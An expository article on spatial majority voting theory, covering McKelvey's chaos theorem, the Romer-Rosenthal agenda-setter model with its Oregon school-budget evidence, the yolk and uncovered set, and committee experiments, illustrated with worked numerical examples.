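The three proposals in the town follow this pattern. The reflection of (2,2) across the line through A and B is (2,−2), and the actual proposal was (2,−1.9). The next reflection, across the line through B and C, is (7.9,4), and the last, across the line through A and C, is (−7.8,3.9). Each proposal is slightly short of the reflection so that the voters on the line strictly prefer it. The policy's distance from the centre c, at about (1.76,1.76), rises from 0.3 to 3.7, then 6.4, then 9.7.

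The argument works only if the policy has room to move outward. If the town can't cut road spending below last year's level, for example, it can't adopt (−7.7,3.9), and the chain would have to go through other policies, if that is possible.

McKelvey's second theorem, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), drops the Euclidean assumption. It requires only that a continuous function can represent each voter's preferences and that no two voters have identical preferences within any small region. Majority cycles should then generally extend through the whole space, so that a chain connects almost any two policies. Any exception would have to satisfy extremely restrictive conditions at the edge of the cycling region. This result is slightly weaker than the Euclidean one, which connects every pair of policies, but it means that the cycles don't depend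 on voters having circular indifference curves.

The 1979 theorem also covers voting rules other than simple majority, as long as exactly one side can win whenever the voters split into two camps. Simple majority meets this requirement when the number of voters is odd, but not when it is even, because neither side can win an equal split.

When majority votes cycle, a group might still try to choose a policy by treating as acceptable any policy that can be reached from every alternative through a chain of majority votes. McKelvey concluded that this criterion is useless in the models that interest economists, because almost every policy meets it.

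The theorems also seemed to imply that an *agenda setter*, the actor who alone decides which proposals come to a vote, has enormous power. As Miller describes McKelvey's argument, a setter who knew every voter's preferences and could rely on everyone to vote sincerely could design a series of votes that led from any status quo to the setter's ideal point. Others concluded more broadly that "anything can happen" under majority rule. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some scholars thought the results made a science of politics impossible, while others were less alarmed.

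The theorems don't justify the broader conclusion, because they prove only that a chain exists, not that anyone will propose its steps in the right order. A chain may also need large jumps across the space and many votes, and later work on the yolk measures how many. McKelvey's result describes what a very well-informed setter could do with patient, short-sighted voters and no limit on the number of votes.

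### Schofield's continuous paths

Writers often group McKelvey's result with a theorem from Schofield's *Instability of Simple Dynamic Games* (1978) under the name "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem". In McKelvey's result, policy jumps from one point to another, while Schofield studied continuous paths of policy change in which a majority favours each small move. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs.

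Suppose that in the town's first vote, A and B could lower borrowing only gradually from (2,2). Both would gain until the policy reached (2,0), on the straight line between their ideal points. Any further cut would make both worse off, so the majority for cuts would disappear. A jump from (2,2) to (2,−1.9) passes only because it skips (2,0), which both A and B prefer to either policy.

Miller explains that the same thing happens at every median line. On a plane, continuous movement essentially keeps policy inside the Pareto set, the area where any change would make at least one voter worse off. In the town, this is the triangle with corners A, B and C. Policy may still cycle inside the triangle, but it can't gradually drift to a point like (−7.7,3.9). Miller limits this conclusion to two dimensions.

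If a budget changes only by small amounts each year, McKelvey's theorem gives little reason to expect policies that everyone dislikes, even though the core is empty. The risk of such policies is greater where a single vote can replace the whole package of policies.

### Can an even number of voters reach the core?

With an even number of voters, a core can exist at a point that is no voter's ideal. Suppose D joins the town and wants 6 million more of both road spending and borrowing, (6,6). The four ideal points are now the corners of a square, and the diagonals from A to D and from B to C cross at (3,3). No proposal can win the three of four votes needed to defeat (3,3). The ideal points don't have to form a square. If D's ideal point shifted to (7,5), the crossing point and the core would move to (3.5,2.5).

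But an undefeated policy can still fail to defeat some others. If the status quo is (5,3) and someone proposes (3,3), A and C accept while B and D refuse. The vote is tied, so (5,3) stays in force. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022) prove in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* that if the number of voters is even, the core is a single point inside the policy space, and at most one voter has that point as an ideal point, then there is always another policy that the core point can't defeat in one vote. With an odd number of voters, a core point defeats every other policy.

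In the proof, every voter has a favourite policy on each straight line through the core point. The core point can defeat everything else on a line only if it is the favourite of at least two voters. A finite number of voters can't meet this condition on every line at once. The theorem requires only smooth preferences of a standard economic kind, not Euclidean ones.

In September 2026, the same two economists showed that several votes can succeed where one fails. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026), in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations*, prove that a finite chain of majority votes leads to the core point from any other policy. Their theorem assumes that:

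- there are at least two dimensions, and the policy space is convex, so it includes every compromise on the straight line between two available policies;
- the number of voters is even and at least four;
- the voters have Euclidean preferences and vote sincerely;
- their ideal points are all different, and no three lie on one straight line;
- the core is a single point inside the policy space, and it is nobody's ideal point.

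The four-voter town meets these conditions. A, C and D pass a proposal to move from (5,3) to (4,4). A, B and C then pass a proposal to move to (3,3), which could not have beaten (5,3) in a single vote.

Such a core point is common with four voters on a plane, since it requires only that their ideal points form the corners of a convex four-sided figure. With six voters, the three lines joining opposite pairs must all cross at one point, which is again a coincidence. The theorem therefore describes what happens when a suitable core exists, but doesn't show that one is likely.

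The paper's abstract states that the core policy "is reached eventually", but the proof establishes only *accessibility*, which means that a suitable chain exists. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello are more careful in the introduction, where they describe a theoretical possibility of designing votes that end at the core and contrast it with McKelvey's theorem about designing votes that end anywhere.

Sincere voting alone doesn't guarantee that the town reaches (3,3). Any three of the four voters include both ends of a diagonal, and (3,3) lies between them, so every proposal that passes is closer to (3,3) than the policy it replaces, but the policy may never arrive. From (5,3), the town might adopt (3.1,4.9) and then (1.15,2.95), each by three votes to one. These policies are 2, 1.90 and 1.85 units from the core. If the reduction in distance continues to halve at each step, the policy circles the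 core forever and never gets closer than about 1.8 units. To reach the core, someone would have to propose (4,4) or another useful intermediate policy, and then (3,3). No voter's ideal point is (3,3), whereas on a line the core is the median voter's ideal point, which gives that voter a reason to propose it.

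## From 1978: One proposer, one vote and the power of a bad status quo

McKelvey's setter needs a long series of votes, but Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modeled a setter who makes one proposal, which is put to a single vote. If the proposal fails, the status quo stays in force. Romer and Rosenthal had local referendums in mind, where a school superintendent or a highway department writes a budget and residents can only vote yes or no. If residents vote no, the law determines the budget, which may be last year's amount or nothing.

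Even this setter can often move policy well away from the median voter's ideal point, and how far depends on how bad the status quo is.

### The setter's best offer

Let m be the median voter's ideal point, S the setter's, and q the status quo, with q < m < S. With Euclidean preferences and an odd number of voters, the proposals that can pass are those between q and its reflection across m, 2m − q, so the setter needs to satisfy only the median voter.

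If S lies in that interval, the setter proposes S and gets it. If S lies beyond the interval, every policy that can pass is below S, and the setter wants the highest of them. So the setter proposes

S or 2m − q, whichever is smaller.

The median voter is indifferent at exactly 2m − q, and Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes. Under the strict acceptance rule, the setter would have to propose slightly less. The figures below ignore this difference and use m = 50 and S = 90.

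| Status quo | Reflection through 50 | Setter's proposal | Median voter's distance to status quo / proposal | Setter's distance to proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 55 | 5 / 5 | 35 |
| 30 | 70 | 70 | 20 / 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 40 / 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 50 / 40 | 0 |

The median voter's ideal point is 50 in every row. A status quo of 10 is as far from 50 as the setter's ideal point of 90, so the voter finds 90 no worse. The midpoint between the two ideal points is 70, so whenever the status quo is below 30, the voter accepts a policy closer to the setter's ideal point than to their own. The voter gains nothing from the vote until the status quo falls below 10, when the setter could pass a policy above 90 but doesn't want to.

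In a committee where anyone can make proposals, the median voter could turn down 90 and wait for someone to propose 50. Here nobody else can propose, and a no vote brings back the status quo.

The setter has no such power if the status quo is already between m and S. Any change that suits the setter would move policy farther from the median voter, so the status quo stays.

Economists still build on this result. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates it with a legislature that proposes and an executive that can veto. With the status quo at 0, the executive accepts any policy between 0 and twice its ideal point. The paper then considers an executive that may be unable to evaluate some of the policies on offer.

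### Why a lower fallback can mean a bigger budget

The original setter had no ideal point and wanted the largest budget that could pass. Romer and Rosenthal borrowed this assumption from the economist William Niskanen's work on bureaucracy. The setter doesn't have to be selfish, since a school superintendent may sincerely believe that the town needs better schools.

Their central result also doesn't require Euclidean preferences. As long as preferences are single-peaked, lowering a status quo that is already below the median voter's ideal budget never reduces the budget that passes. If a voter prefers a proposal p to a lower status quo q, the voter's ideal point must be above q, because a voter with an ideal point at or below q would prefer q to p. This voter likes any status quo q′ below q even less, since it is farther from the ideal point on the same side. Everyone who would vote for p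 against q would therefore also vote for p against q′, so the proposal loses no votes when the status quo is lowered.

Requiring voter approval for all spending, a rule meant to protect taxpayers, can therefore raise spending. Suppose a school board can spend 45 without asking anyone, and the other figures are as in the table. It will ask for 55 and get it. If voters must instead approve every dollar, the status quo is 0, which means no schools, and the board gets 90. Everyone whose ideal budget is below 72.5 would be better off if the board could spend 45 without approval.

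Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to zero-base budgeting, under which an agency must justify its whole budget from zero instead of starting from last year's. A bill before the US Congress in 1976 would have required such reviews at least every five years to eliminate outdated programs. They argued that a zero base could raise spending on a program most legislators want to keep, because the agency could present its proposal as the only alternative to having no program.

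They acknowledged that this went beyond their formal model. It also requires the agency to keep control of the proposal. If legislators who want less spending can write their own version, the threat of a zero budget is much weaker. And if most legislators would be happy to see the program disappear, zero is close to the median ideal point, so the reform works as its supporters hope.

### A bridge and a changing decisive voter

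In the formula, the median voter decides every vote because the status quo is a point on the same line as the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example shows what happens when the status quo is not on that line.

A highway department wants to replace a bridge and must destroy the old one to build the new one. It wants to spend as much as possible, and three voters must approve the amount. The old bridge is worth something to the voters, but it doesn't correspond to any amount of spending on the new one.

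Romer and Rosenthal drew this with curves, but an example with invented numbers shows the same pattern. For a new bridge, the ideal amounts of voters 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 40 and 60 million. Each voter values a new bridge at their ideal amount at 10 points. Voter 1 loses a point for every 10 million above or below their ideal, voter 2 for every 5 million and voter 3 for every 2 million. All three attach the same value to the old bridge.

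| Value of old bridge | Most that voter 1 / 2 / 3 would accept (millions) | Amount that passes | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 / 80 / 76 | 80 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 / 70 / 72 | 72 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 65 / 62.5 / 69 | 65 | 1 |
| 7 | 50 / 55 / 66 | 55 | 2 |
| 8 | 40 / 50 / 64 | 40 | 1 |
| 9 | 30 / 45 / 62 | none | none |

The department needs two votes, so it asks for the largest amount that two voters will accept. The decisive voter is the one whose limit keeps it from asking for more. Which voter that is changes as the old bridge improves, because the voters' limits fall at different speeds. When the old bridge has a value of 8, voter 3 accepts only amounts between 56 and 64 million, which neither of the others will accept, so the department has to settle for the most that voters 1 and 2 will both accept.

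In the first three rows, every voter would prefer a cheaper bridge, since nobody's ideal is above 60 million. They approve the expensive one because the old bridge is worse and nobody else can propose a cheaper replacement. A standard cost-benefit analysis would choose the same size of new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, provided replacing it was worthwhile.

Open competition can produce a majority cycle here. If the old bridge is worth 8.5, voters 1 and 2 choose a 34-million bridge over it, voters 2 and 3 choose a 40-million bridge over that one, and voters 1 and 3 choose the old bridge over the 40-million bridge. This happens even though each voter's preferences over spending are single-peaked. A single proposer at least produces a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal counted in favor of agenda control.

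### Two issues and a choice of allies

In two dimensions there is usually no median voter, so the setter must choose which majority to satisfy. Suppose three voters have ideal points at (2,0), (0,3) and (−2,−1), the status quo is (0,0), and the setter's ideal point is (8,0).

The setter would like to move policy straight along the horizontal axis. The voter at (2,0) would accept a move as far as (4,0), but the voter at (0,3) would reject it, because (4,0) is 5 units from that voter and the status quo is only 3. To win that vote, the setter has to compromise on the vertical issue.

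The best proposal is the reflection of the status quo across the line through these two voters' ideal points:

1. The line through (2,0) and (0,3) is 3x + 2y = 6.
2. The point on it closest to the origin is (18/13, 12/13).
3. Going twice as far gives (36/13, 24/13), or about (2.77,1.85).

This is the far corner of the lens where the two acceptance circles overlap, and it is the point in the lens closest to the setter. Both voters are indifferent because they are as far from this point as from the status quo, 2 units for one and 3 for the other. The setter's distance from policy falls from 8 units to 5.55. The voter at (−2,−1) votes no, and that voter's distance from policy rises from 2.24 units to 5.55.

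The other possible majorities are worse for the setter. With the votes of (2,0) and (−2,−1), the setter could bring policy no closer than 7.81. The remaining pair accepts only proposals that move policy farther from the setter.

A bad status quo also helps the setter when policy has two dimensions. If the status quo is (−4,−3), the setter can pass a policy at about (6.75,0.47). The voters at (2,0) and (0,3) supply the majority, although the policy is 4.78 and 7.21 units from them, respectively, and only 1.33 units from the setter's ideal point.

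The single vote still limits the setter, who gets close to (8,0) but can't reach it. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and Bloedel, 2023) studies a different problem, in which the setter can make several proposals in turn.

### Uncertain turnout and repeat votes

In a literature review, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (1990) wrote that the basic model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes that the setter knows every voter's preferences, that everyone votes, and that there is no second attempt. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) relaxed the last two assumptions by having each citizen vote with some fixed probability and allowing the setter to try again after a defeat.

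Suppose the median ideal budget among those who vote is equally likely to be 40 or 60. The status quo is 10, and the setter wants the largest budget on average. A proposal of 70 passes in either case. A proposal of 110 passes only if the median is 60; otherwise the budget stays at 10, so the average budget is 60. With only one vote, the setter therefore proposes 70.

With two votes, and turnout drawn afresh each time, the setter does better by proposing 110 first and falling back on 70 if that fails. The average budget is then 90. Romer and Rosenthal showed that, in general, the setter should plan a series of declining proposals. They assumed that voters don't anticipate the later, lower proposals. A voter who expected the 70 would have good reason to vote against the 110.

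Uncertain turnout can also break the rule that a worse status quo leads to a bigger request. In the single-vote example, raising the status quo from 10 to 30 lowers the safe proposal to 50. A proposal of 90 passes half the time and otherwise leaves 30, for an average of 60, so the setter proposes 90. The better status quo raises the request from 70 to 90 because defeat is now less harmful to the setter.

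Voters may also not know what will happen if they reject a proposal. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studied a setter who alone knows the true status quo. The size of the request can then affect what voters expect to happen if they refuse it, and a clever setter takes this into account.

### A second proposer

Romer and Rosenthal ended their 1978 paper by asking whether competition for the setter's position would bring policy back to the median, and the answer depends on what the competitor wants.

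Suppose again that m = 50, S = 90 and q = 10, but a rival can offer one amendment. The voters choose between the proposal and the amendment, then between the winner and the status quo. If the rival's ideal point is 20, proposing 90 works out badly for the setter because the rival can offer 20, which wins because it is closer to 50. A proposal of 60 lets the rival pass something just above 40. The setter does best by proposing 50, which no amendment can defeat.

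A rival at 70 restrains the setter much less, because both want more than the median voter does. The rival can amend any higher proposal to 70, and the setter has no reason to go lower, so policy ends up at 70. A rival who wants more than the setter wouldn't restrain the setter at all.

Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman (2015) base a theory of legislatures on this kind of competition. In their model, the minority party has a guaranteed right to amend the majority party's proposal, and the leaders of both parties can spend resources to win votes.

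A setter can accidentally create competition by offering voters two proposals. In the early 1980s, Oregon school districts could put two budget proposals to the voters at once. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) tested the prediction that a setter with this option should still make only one proposal, because a second could let voters refuse the large budget without falling back on the status quo.

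### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school referendums fit the model unusually well. Each district could levy an amount called its tax base without a vote. Anything more needed the voters' approval, and school officials wrote the proposal. The tax base could grow by 6 percent a year, and Romer and Rosenthal traced its starting point to spending in 1916. Similar districts could therefore have very different status quos for reasons that current officials didn't control. Many districts had no tax base, or one too small to keep the schools open.

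Schools did close when voters refused to fund them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (September 1987) reported that this had happened nine times since 1976.

If officials proposed the median voter's ideal budget, the size of the tax base shouldn't affect spending, but if they used closure as a threat, districts with a very low tax base should spend more. The setter model also predicts close votes, because a proposal of 2m − q puts the cut point at m and about half the voters vote for it. A proposal of m would pass easily against a very bad status quo.

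In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) report that two earlier Oregon studies explained spending significantly better when they included the status quo than when they used a standard median-voter equation. Their own study covered 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated how the status quo affected the proposals and the votes, allowing for family income, the local tax cost of spending and the number of students per household.

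The funding level below which schools couldn't operate, estimated from the data, was about 211 dollars per student. Districts just below this level proposed 14.3 percent more spending than districts just above it. First proposals typically got a yes vote of about 53.5 percent. An official who overshot by 50 dollars per student could expect the yes vote to fall to 44.6 percent.

The close votes and the jump at 211 dollars both fit a setter who could threaten voters with a bad status quo. But above 211 dollars, a status quo 10 percent higher went with proposals nearly 2 percent higher, while the simple formula predicts lower proposals. Uncertain turnout could explain this, as in the gambling example, but differences in tastes could explain it more simply. As Linhares (2011) explains in *Recent History of Oregon's Property Tax System*, voters could approve a larger tax base at a regular election.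 A district whose residents cared a lot about schools might therefore have both a large tax base and large budgets, even without a threat.

Ladha and colleagues also found that voters behaved as if state aid didn't exist. The aid averaged $229 per student, and each dollar of it went into extra spending, with no cut in local taxes. Overlooking the aid also led many voters to think a failed referendum would leave the schools with too little money to open, when the aid would have lifted most districts above that threshold. This misperception helps the setter, and it complicates the test because votes depend on what voters believe the status quo to be.

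The repeat votes fit the theory badly. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Under the theory, officials whose first proposal failed should have offered a smaller one next. But of the 42 failed first proposals, officials resubmitted 16 unchanged and made three slightly larger. They cut only ten by more than 2 percent.

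Districts sometimes approve a budget they have just rejected. Ladha and colleagues point to a Michigan district where an identical budget failed and then passed after turnout rose, especially among women with school-age children. Some Oregon districts also had fewer no votes the second time even though more people voted, so some residents may have changed their minds as closure got closer. Voting no is less risky when another vote is coming than at the last vote, when it may close the schools.

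### Whose budget was it?

Many tests compare actual spending with what a voter of median income would want, assuming that this person is the median voter. *Is the Median Voter Decisive?* examines two California referendums on lowering the majority required for local school bonds, and concludes that the decisive voter had a below-median income. If so, these tests use the wrong voter, and a gap between actual spending and what the median-income voter wants doesn't prove that a setter exploited anyone.

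District size also seems to matter. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 New York districts that voted on budgets for 1975–76. Large districts behaved more like budget maximizers, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found a similar mixture in Oregon between 1981 and 1986. The median voter's characteristics helped explain spending, but large districts also used low status quos to get more than voters wanted. Perhaps bluffing is harder in a small town, where residents know the superintendent and can argue over the budget before the vote.

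### The safety net of 1987 to 1990

A better test would change only the status quo. Oregon came close to this in May 1987, when 55.5 percent of voters approved a "safety net" for schools. If a referendum failed, the district could now levy its tax base or the last levy its voters had approved, whichever was higher, so rejecting a budget no longer meant closing the schools.

In *The twilight of the setter?* (2017), Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used this change to revisit the model. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the status quo as a threat.

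Suppose a district had a status quo of 10 and a median ideal point of 50, so that the setter formula gave an approved budget of 90. The safety net turns 90 into the new status quo. No larger budget can pass, because the median voter already finds 90 too high, but officials keep the increase they won under the threat of reverting to 10. The safety net made no allowance for inflation or growing enrollment, so the real value of that 90 per student would shrink year by year.

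Districts did get stuck on the safety net, and by late September 1987 it was keeping 37 of the state's 304 districts running, with about 65,000 students. In Hillsboro, voters rejected a 2.5-million-dollar levy two weeks into the school year, and the district cut 50 teachers. Critics started calling the measure a "safety noose". *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* (Mathis, 1989) reports that 48 districts were on the safety net by May 1989.

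Voters might have rejected many of these levies anyway. Oregon's economy was sluggish, and Linhares reports that property taxes rose 114 percent over the 1980s while assessed property values rose 53 percent. The safety net also took effect statewide at once, so its effect is harder to separate from a general revolt against taxes. One test is to look at districts that already had adequate tax bases. The safety net changed little for them, so a general revolt should have reduced their yes votes too, while the setter model predicts the largest change in districts that had faced closure.

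The experiment ended early when Oregon voters passed Measure 5 in November 1990. The measure capped property taxes for schools and required the state to replace the lost revenue.

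## From 1979: Limits on how far majority votes can wander

McKelvey proved that, without a core, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. Yet Miller notes that actual decisions look fairly predictable and stable. Some theorists attribute this to legislative rules, which block many of the proposals such a chain needs. Others found that the geometry of the ideal points limits how far outward each majority vote can move policy, though a single vote can bring it back from far away.

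### One issue at a time

In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) examined how legislatures divide work among committees, give each committee jurisdiction over certain issues, and limit how other members can amend its proposals. Shepsle showed that these arrangements, together with members' preferences, can produce a *structure-induced equilibrium*, a policy that survives because the rules keep out the proposals that would defeat it.

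A simple example is a rule that each proposal may change only one issue. In the three-voter town, A's ideal point is (0,0), B's is (6,0) and C's is (0,6), where the numbers are changes in road spending and borrowing since last year. With Euclidean preferences, the road spending a voter likes best doesn't depend on borrowing, so Black's theorem applies to each issue separately. The voters' ideal changes are 0, 6 and 0 for road spending and 0, 0 and 6 for borrowing, so the median is 0 on both issues. The stable policy is therefore (0,0), A's ideal point.

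From a status quo of (2,2), the town reaches (0,0) in two votes. A and C cut road spending to reach (0,2), then A and B cut borrowing to reach (0,0). B and C both prefer (2,2) to (0,0) and together form a majority, but restoring (2,2) would take a proposal that changes road spending and borrowing at once.

The outcome also depends on what counts as an issue. Suppose the town votes instead on the sum of the two changes and on the difference between them, which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. The voters' ideal sums are 0, 6 and 6, and their ideal differences are 0, 6 and −6. The medians are 6 and 0, so the stable policy is now (3,3), although nobody's preferences have changed. Other angles give other results:

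| Axes rotated by | Stable policy | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (roads and borrowing) | (0,0) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 30° | (2.6,1.5) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 45° (sum and difference) | (3,3) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 80° | (0.2,1.0) | 1.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

If the voters foresee these results and can vote on the axes, the cycling returns. B and C would replace the original axes with the 45-degree ones. A and B would then switch to 30 degrees, A and C to 80 degrees, and B and C back to 45. Bianco, Kam and colleagues (2017), in *The uncovered set and its applications*, note more generally that majorities can usually vote on procedures too. Rules can therefore stabilise policy only if they are harder to change than the policy itself.

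Shepsle and Weingast (1981) argued in *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice* that legislatures are stable because restrictions on trading votes across issues stop majorities from putting together every package they would prefer. They rejected the explanation that the trades themselves produce stability.

### The yolk

The geometric limits are based on median lines, which all meet at one point only if there is a core. Usually they don't meet, but they may still all pass through a small area. The *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre, c, is a kind of two-dimensional median, and its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from having a core. When r is zero, c is the core.

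For three voters, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points. The triangle's sides are median lines, and every other median line enters the triangle through a corner and crosses the circle. The town's triangle has a right angle, so the radius is half the amount by which the two short sides together exceed the long one, which is (6 + 6 − 8.49)/2, or about 1.76. The centre is at about (1.76, 1.76).

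The yolk is harder to find for larger groups. *Computing the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games without Computing Median Lines* (2019) cites a 1992 proof by Stone and Tovey that the median lines passing through two ideal points don't always determine the yolk, so checking only those lines isn't a reliable shortcut.

The radius limits how far one vote can move policy outward. With an odd number of voters on a plane, a proposal p that defeats x must be less than 2r farther from the centre than x is:

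1. Draw the perpendicular bisector between x and p. Since p wins, the median line parallel to the bisector lies on p's side of it.
2. That median line meets the yolk at some point y. Because y is on p's side of the bisector, it is closer to p than to x.
3. Since y is at most r from the centre, d(c, p) ≤ r + d(y, p) < r + d(y, x).
4. For the same reason, d(y, x) ≤ r + d(c, x). Therefore d(c, p) < d(c, x) + 2r.

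In the town, 2r is about 3.5. All three steps in the chain from (2,2) to (−7.7,3.9) stay within this limit, although two of them come close to it:

| Change | Distance from centre | Outward movement |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) to (2,−1.9) | 0.3 → 3.7 | 3.3 |
| (2,−1.9) to (7.8,3.9) | 3.7 → 6.4 | 2.7 |
| (7.8,3.9) to (−7.7,3.9) | 6.4 → 9.7 | 3.3 |

Similar reasoning shows that x loses to every policy more than 2r closer to the centre. This makes it much easier to return than to leave. The town would need at least 29 votes to get from (2,2) to a policy 100 units from the centre, and someone would have to choose each proposal carefully. Any proposal within 96 units of the centre would then win, so a single vote could return the town to (2,2). Miller adds that a chain moving outward at nearly the maximum rate must jump wildly from one side of the space to the other, which voters would presumably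 notice.

How much this limits a setter depends on the size of the yolk. According to Miller, Tovey proved that if ideal points are a random sample from a distribution with a suitable centre, the yolk's expected radius shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. In simulations, the radius with several hundred voters was about a quarter of the radius with a handful. If the radius were 0.1, a setter would need more than 50 votes to move policy 10 units out from the centre.

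Real legislators cluster by party, unlike a random sample of voters. Miller gives an example with 435 voters, 218 clustered on the left and 217 on the right, much like the US House of Representatives. Nearly all the median lines cross in a small area between the clusters, but at least one runs along the inner edge of the majority cluster. The yolk must reach that line too, so it is much larger than it would be without clusters and sits next to the majority. If one voter moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would move to the other side.

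### The uncovered set

The yolk also limits which policies are worth proposing. A policy x *covers* y if x defeats y and everything that y defeats. For example, x covers y if everyone is closer to x than to y, because anyone who would choose y over some third policy would also choose x over it. The *uncovered set* contains every policy that no other policy covers. Miller introduced it in 1980 for finite lists of alternatives, and McKelvey extended it to spatial voting in 1986.

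If there are no ties, an uncovered policy x can defeat any other policy y in one or two votes. If x doesn't defeat y directly, x must defeat some z that y doesn't, since otherwise y would cover x. A majority can then replace y with z, and z with x.

McKelvey showed that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the yolk's centre, c. The proof applies the 2r bound twice. Suppose y is more than 4r from c. Then c defeats y, because y is more than 2r from c. Anything y defeats must also be more than 2r from c, so c defeats that as well. Therefore c covers y.

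In the town, 4r is about 7, and a circle of that radius contains the whole triangle, so the bound adds little. It is far more informative for a large electorate with a small yolk. It is also loose, since in the many examples Miller computed, the edge of the uncovered set was generally between 2r and 2.5r from the centre.

Candidates and voters have good reasons to avoid covered policies. A candidate who cares only about winning gains nothing by choosing y when x covers it, because x does at least as well against every rival platform and better against some. Voters who look ahead also reach uncovered policies under the usual amendment procedure, in which each winner faces the next proposal. Miller lists free coalition formation and open agendas among the other processes that lead to uncovered policies. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues report that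 research suggests the same for most reasonable agendas.

These arguments do not limit how far a McKelvey-style setter can lead sincere voters. Each of the three policies that the town's chain reached won its vote, even though all three are covered, because for each one there is another policy that every voter prefers.

### Committees without a core in the laboratory

Fiorina and Plott (1978) tested 65 committees of five people in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*. Palfrey (2014) describes the procedure in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Each committee chose a point on a blackboard grid. Members earned more money when the final point was closer to their own ideal point, with circles or ellipses marking equally good outcomes. Everyone earned little at the starting point. Anyone could propose another point, the winner of each vote became the new status quo, and the session ended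 when a majority voted to adjourn. Members couldn't tell each other how much money they could make, which made side deals difficult.

In 50 of the committees, the members' ideal points produced a core. Only 10 committees chose it exactly, but most ended nearby. In one series with the core at (61,69), the average outcome was (60,72). For the other 15 committees, Fiorina and Plott moved one member's ideal point slightly so that there was no core. The outcomes still clustered, with less than half the variance of those from committees with a core but low payments. None of the theories Fiorina and Plott were comparing explained this clustering well, and they wondered whether a better one was "waiting to be discovered and used."

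The result is less surprising given that a small departure from perfect symmetry produces a small yolk, so there is no reason to expect outcomes to scatter suddenly when the core disappears. It also doesn't contradict McKelvey, because these committees had no setter. Anyone could make a proposal, and a majority could stop whenever it liked.

The stopping rule also mattered. An earlier experiment by other researchers ended once a proposal had defeated five others. Fiorina and Plott calculated that this rule would have changed 17 of the 40 outcomes in their largest series, assuming members behaved the same way.

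Higher payments also brought outcomes closer to the core, which the plain acceptance rule can't explain, because multiplying everyone's payoffs doesn't change which option is closer. Palfrey describes Salant and Goodstein's explanation that members ignore gains below some threshold. Higher payments raise more gains above the threshold, so fewer policies can survive. A threshold would also stop many outward chains. In the town, no voter who supported a step gained more than 0.13 units from it, so voters who ignored gains that small would have rejected the first proposal.

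Other experiments changed the rules. Kormendi and Plott gave one member the power to block proposals, which expanded the core from a point to the line segment between that point and the blocker's ideal point. The outcomes closely matched this prediction. Herzberg and Wilson charged every member a fee whenever a proposal passed. Even a small fee can create a core where there was none, but when a core already existed, the fees made outcomes more scattered. Palfrey takes this as a sign that members anticipated later votes, which sincere voters wouldn't do.

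Committees can also choose a fair outcome over the core. Eavey and Miller designed a non-spatial experiment in which the two differed, and their committees chose the fair outcome eight times out of ten. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees with fixed preferences make repeated decisions using two of Fiorina and Plott's layouts. Their choices moved away from the core over time, so the clustering seen in a single session may not last.

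### Testing the uncovered set

For decades, nobody could check whether these outcomes fell in the uncovered set, because nobody could calculate its shape for five voters. McKelvey had suggested laying a fine grid over the space and testing every point against every other. By the early 2000s, computers were fast enough to do this. Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006), in *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, reanalysed the older experiments with this method. Grofman and Godfrey (2014), in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making*, report that 90 percent of outcomes across nearly a dozen experiments fell inside the uncovered set. In Fiorina and Plott's committees without a core, 12 of 15 outcomes fell inside it.

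A high success rate means little if the uncovered set is large, and Palfrey objects that without a core it often covers much of the Pareto set. *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, by Bianco, Lynch and colleagues, reports new experiments that help answer this objection. They used two layouts of five ideal points and two of 35. In each pair, shifting one or a few ideal points moved the uncovered set. The 35-member groups had ideal points in two party-like clusters, and members communicated little or not at all.

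| Layout | Sessions | Outcomes inside the uncovered set | Inside or within one grid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, first layout | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Five members, second layout | 28 | 17 | 21 |
| 35 members, first layout | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| 35 members, second layout | 22 | 10 | 13 |

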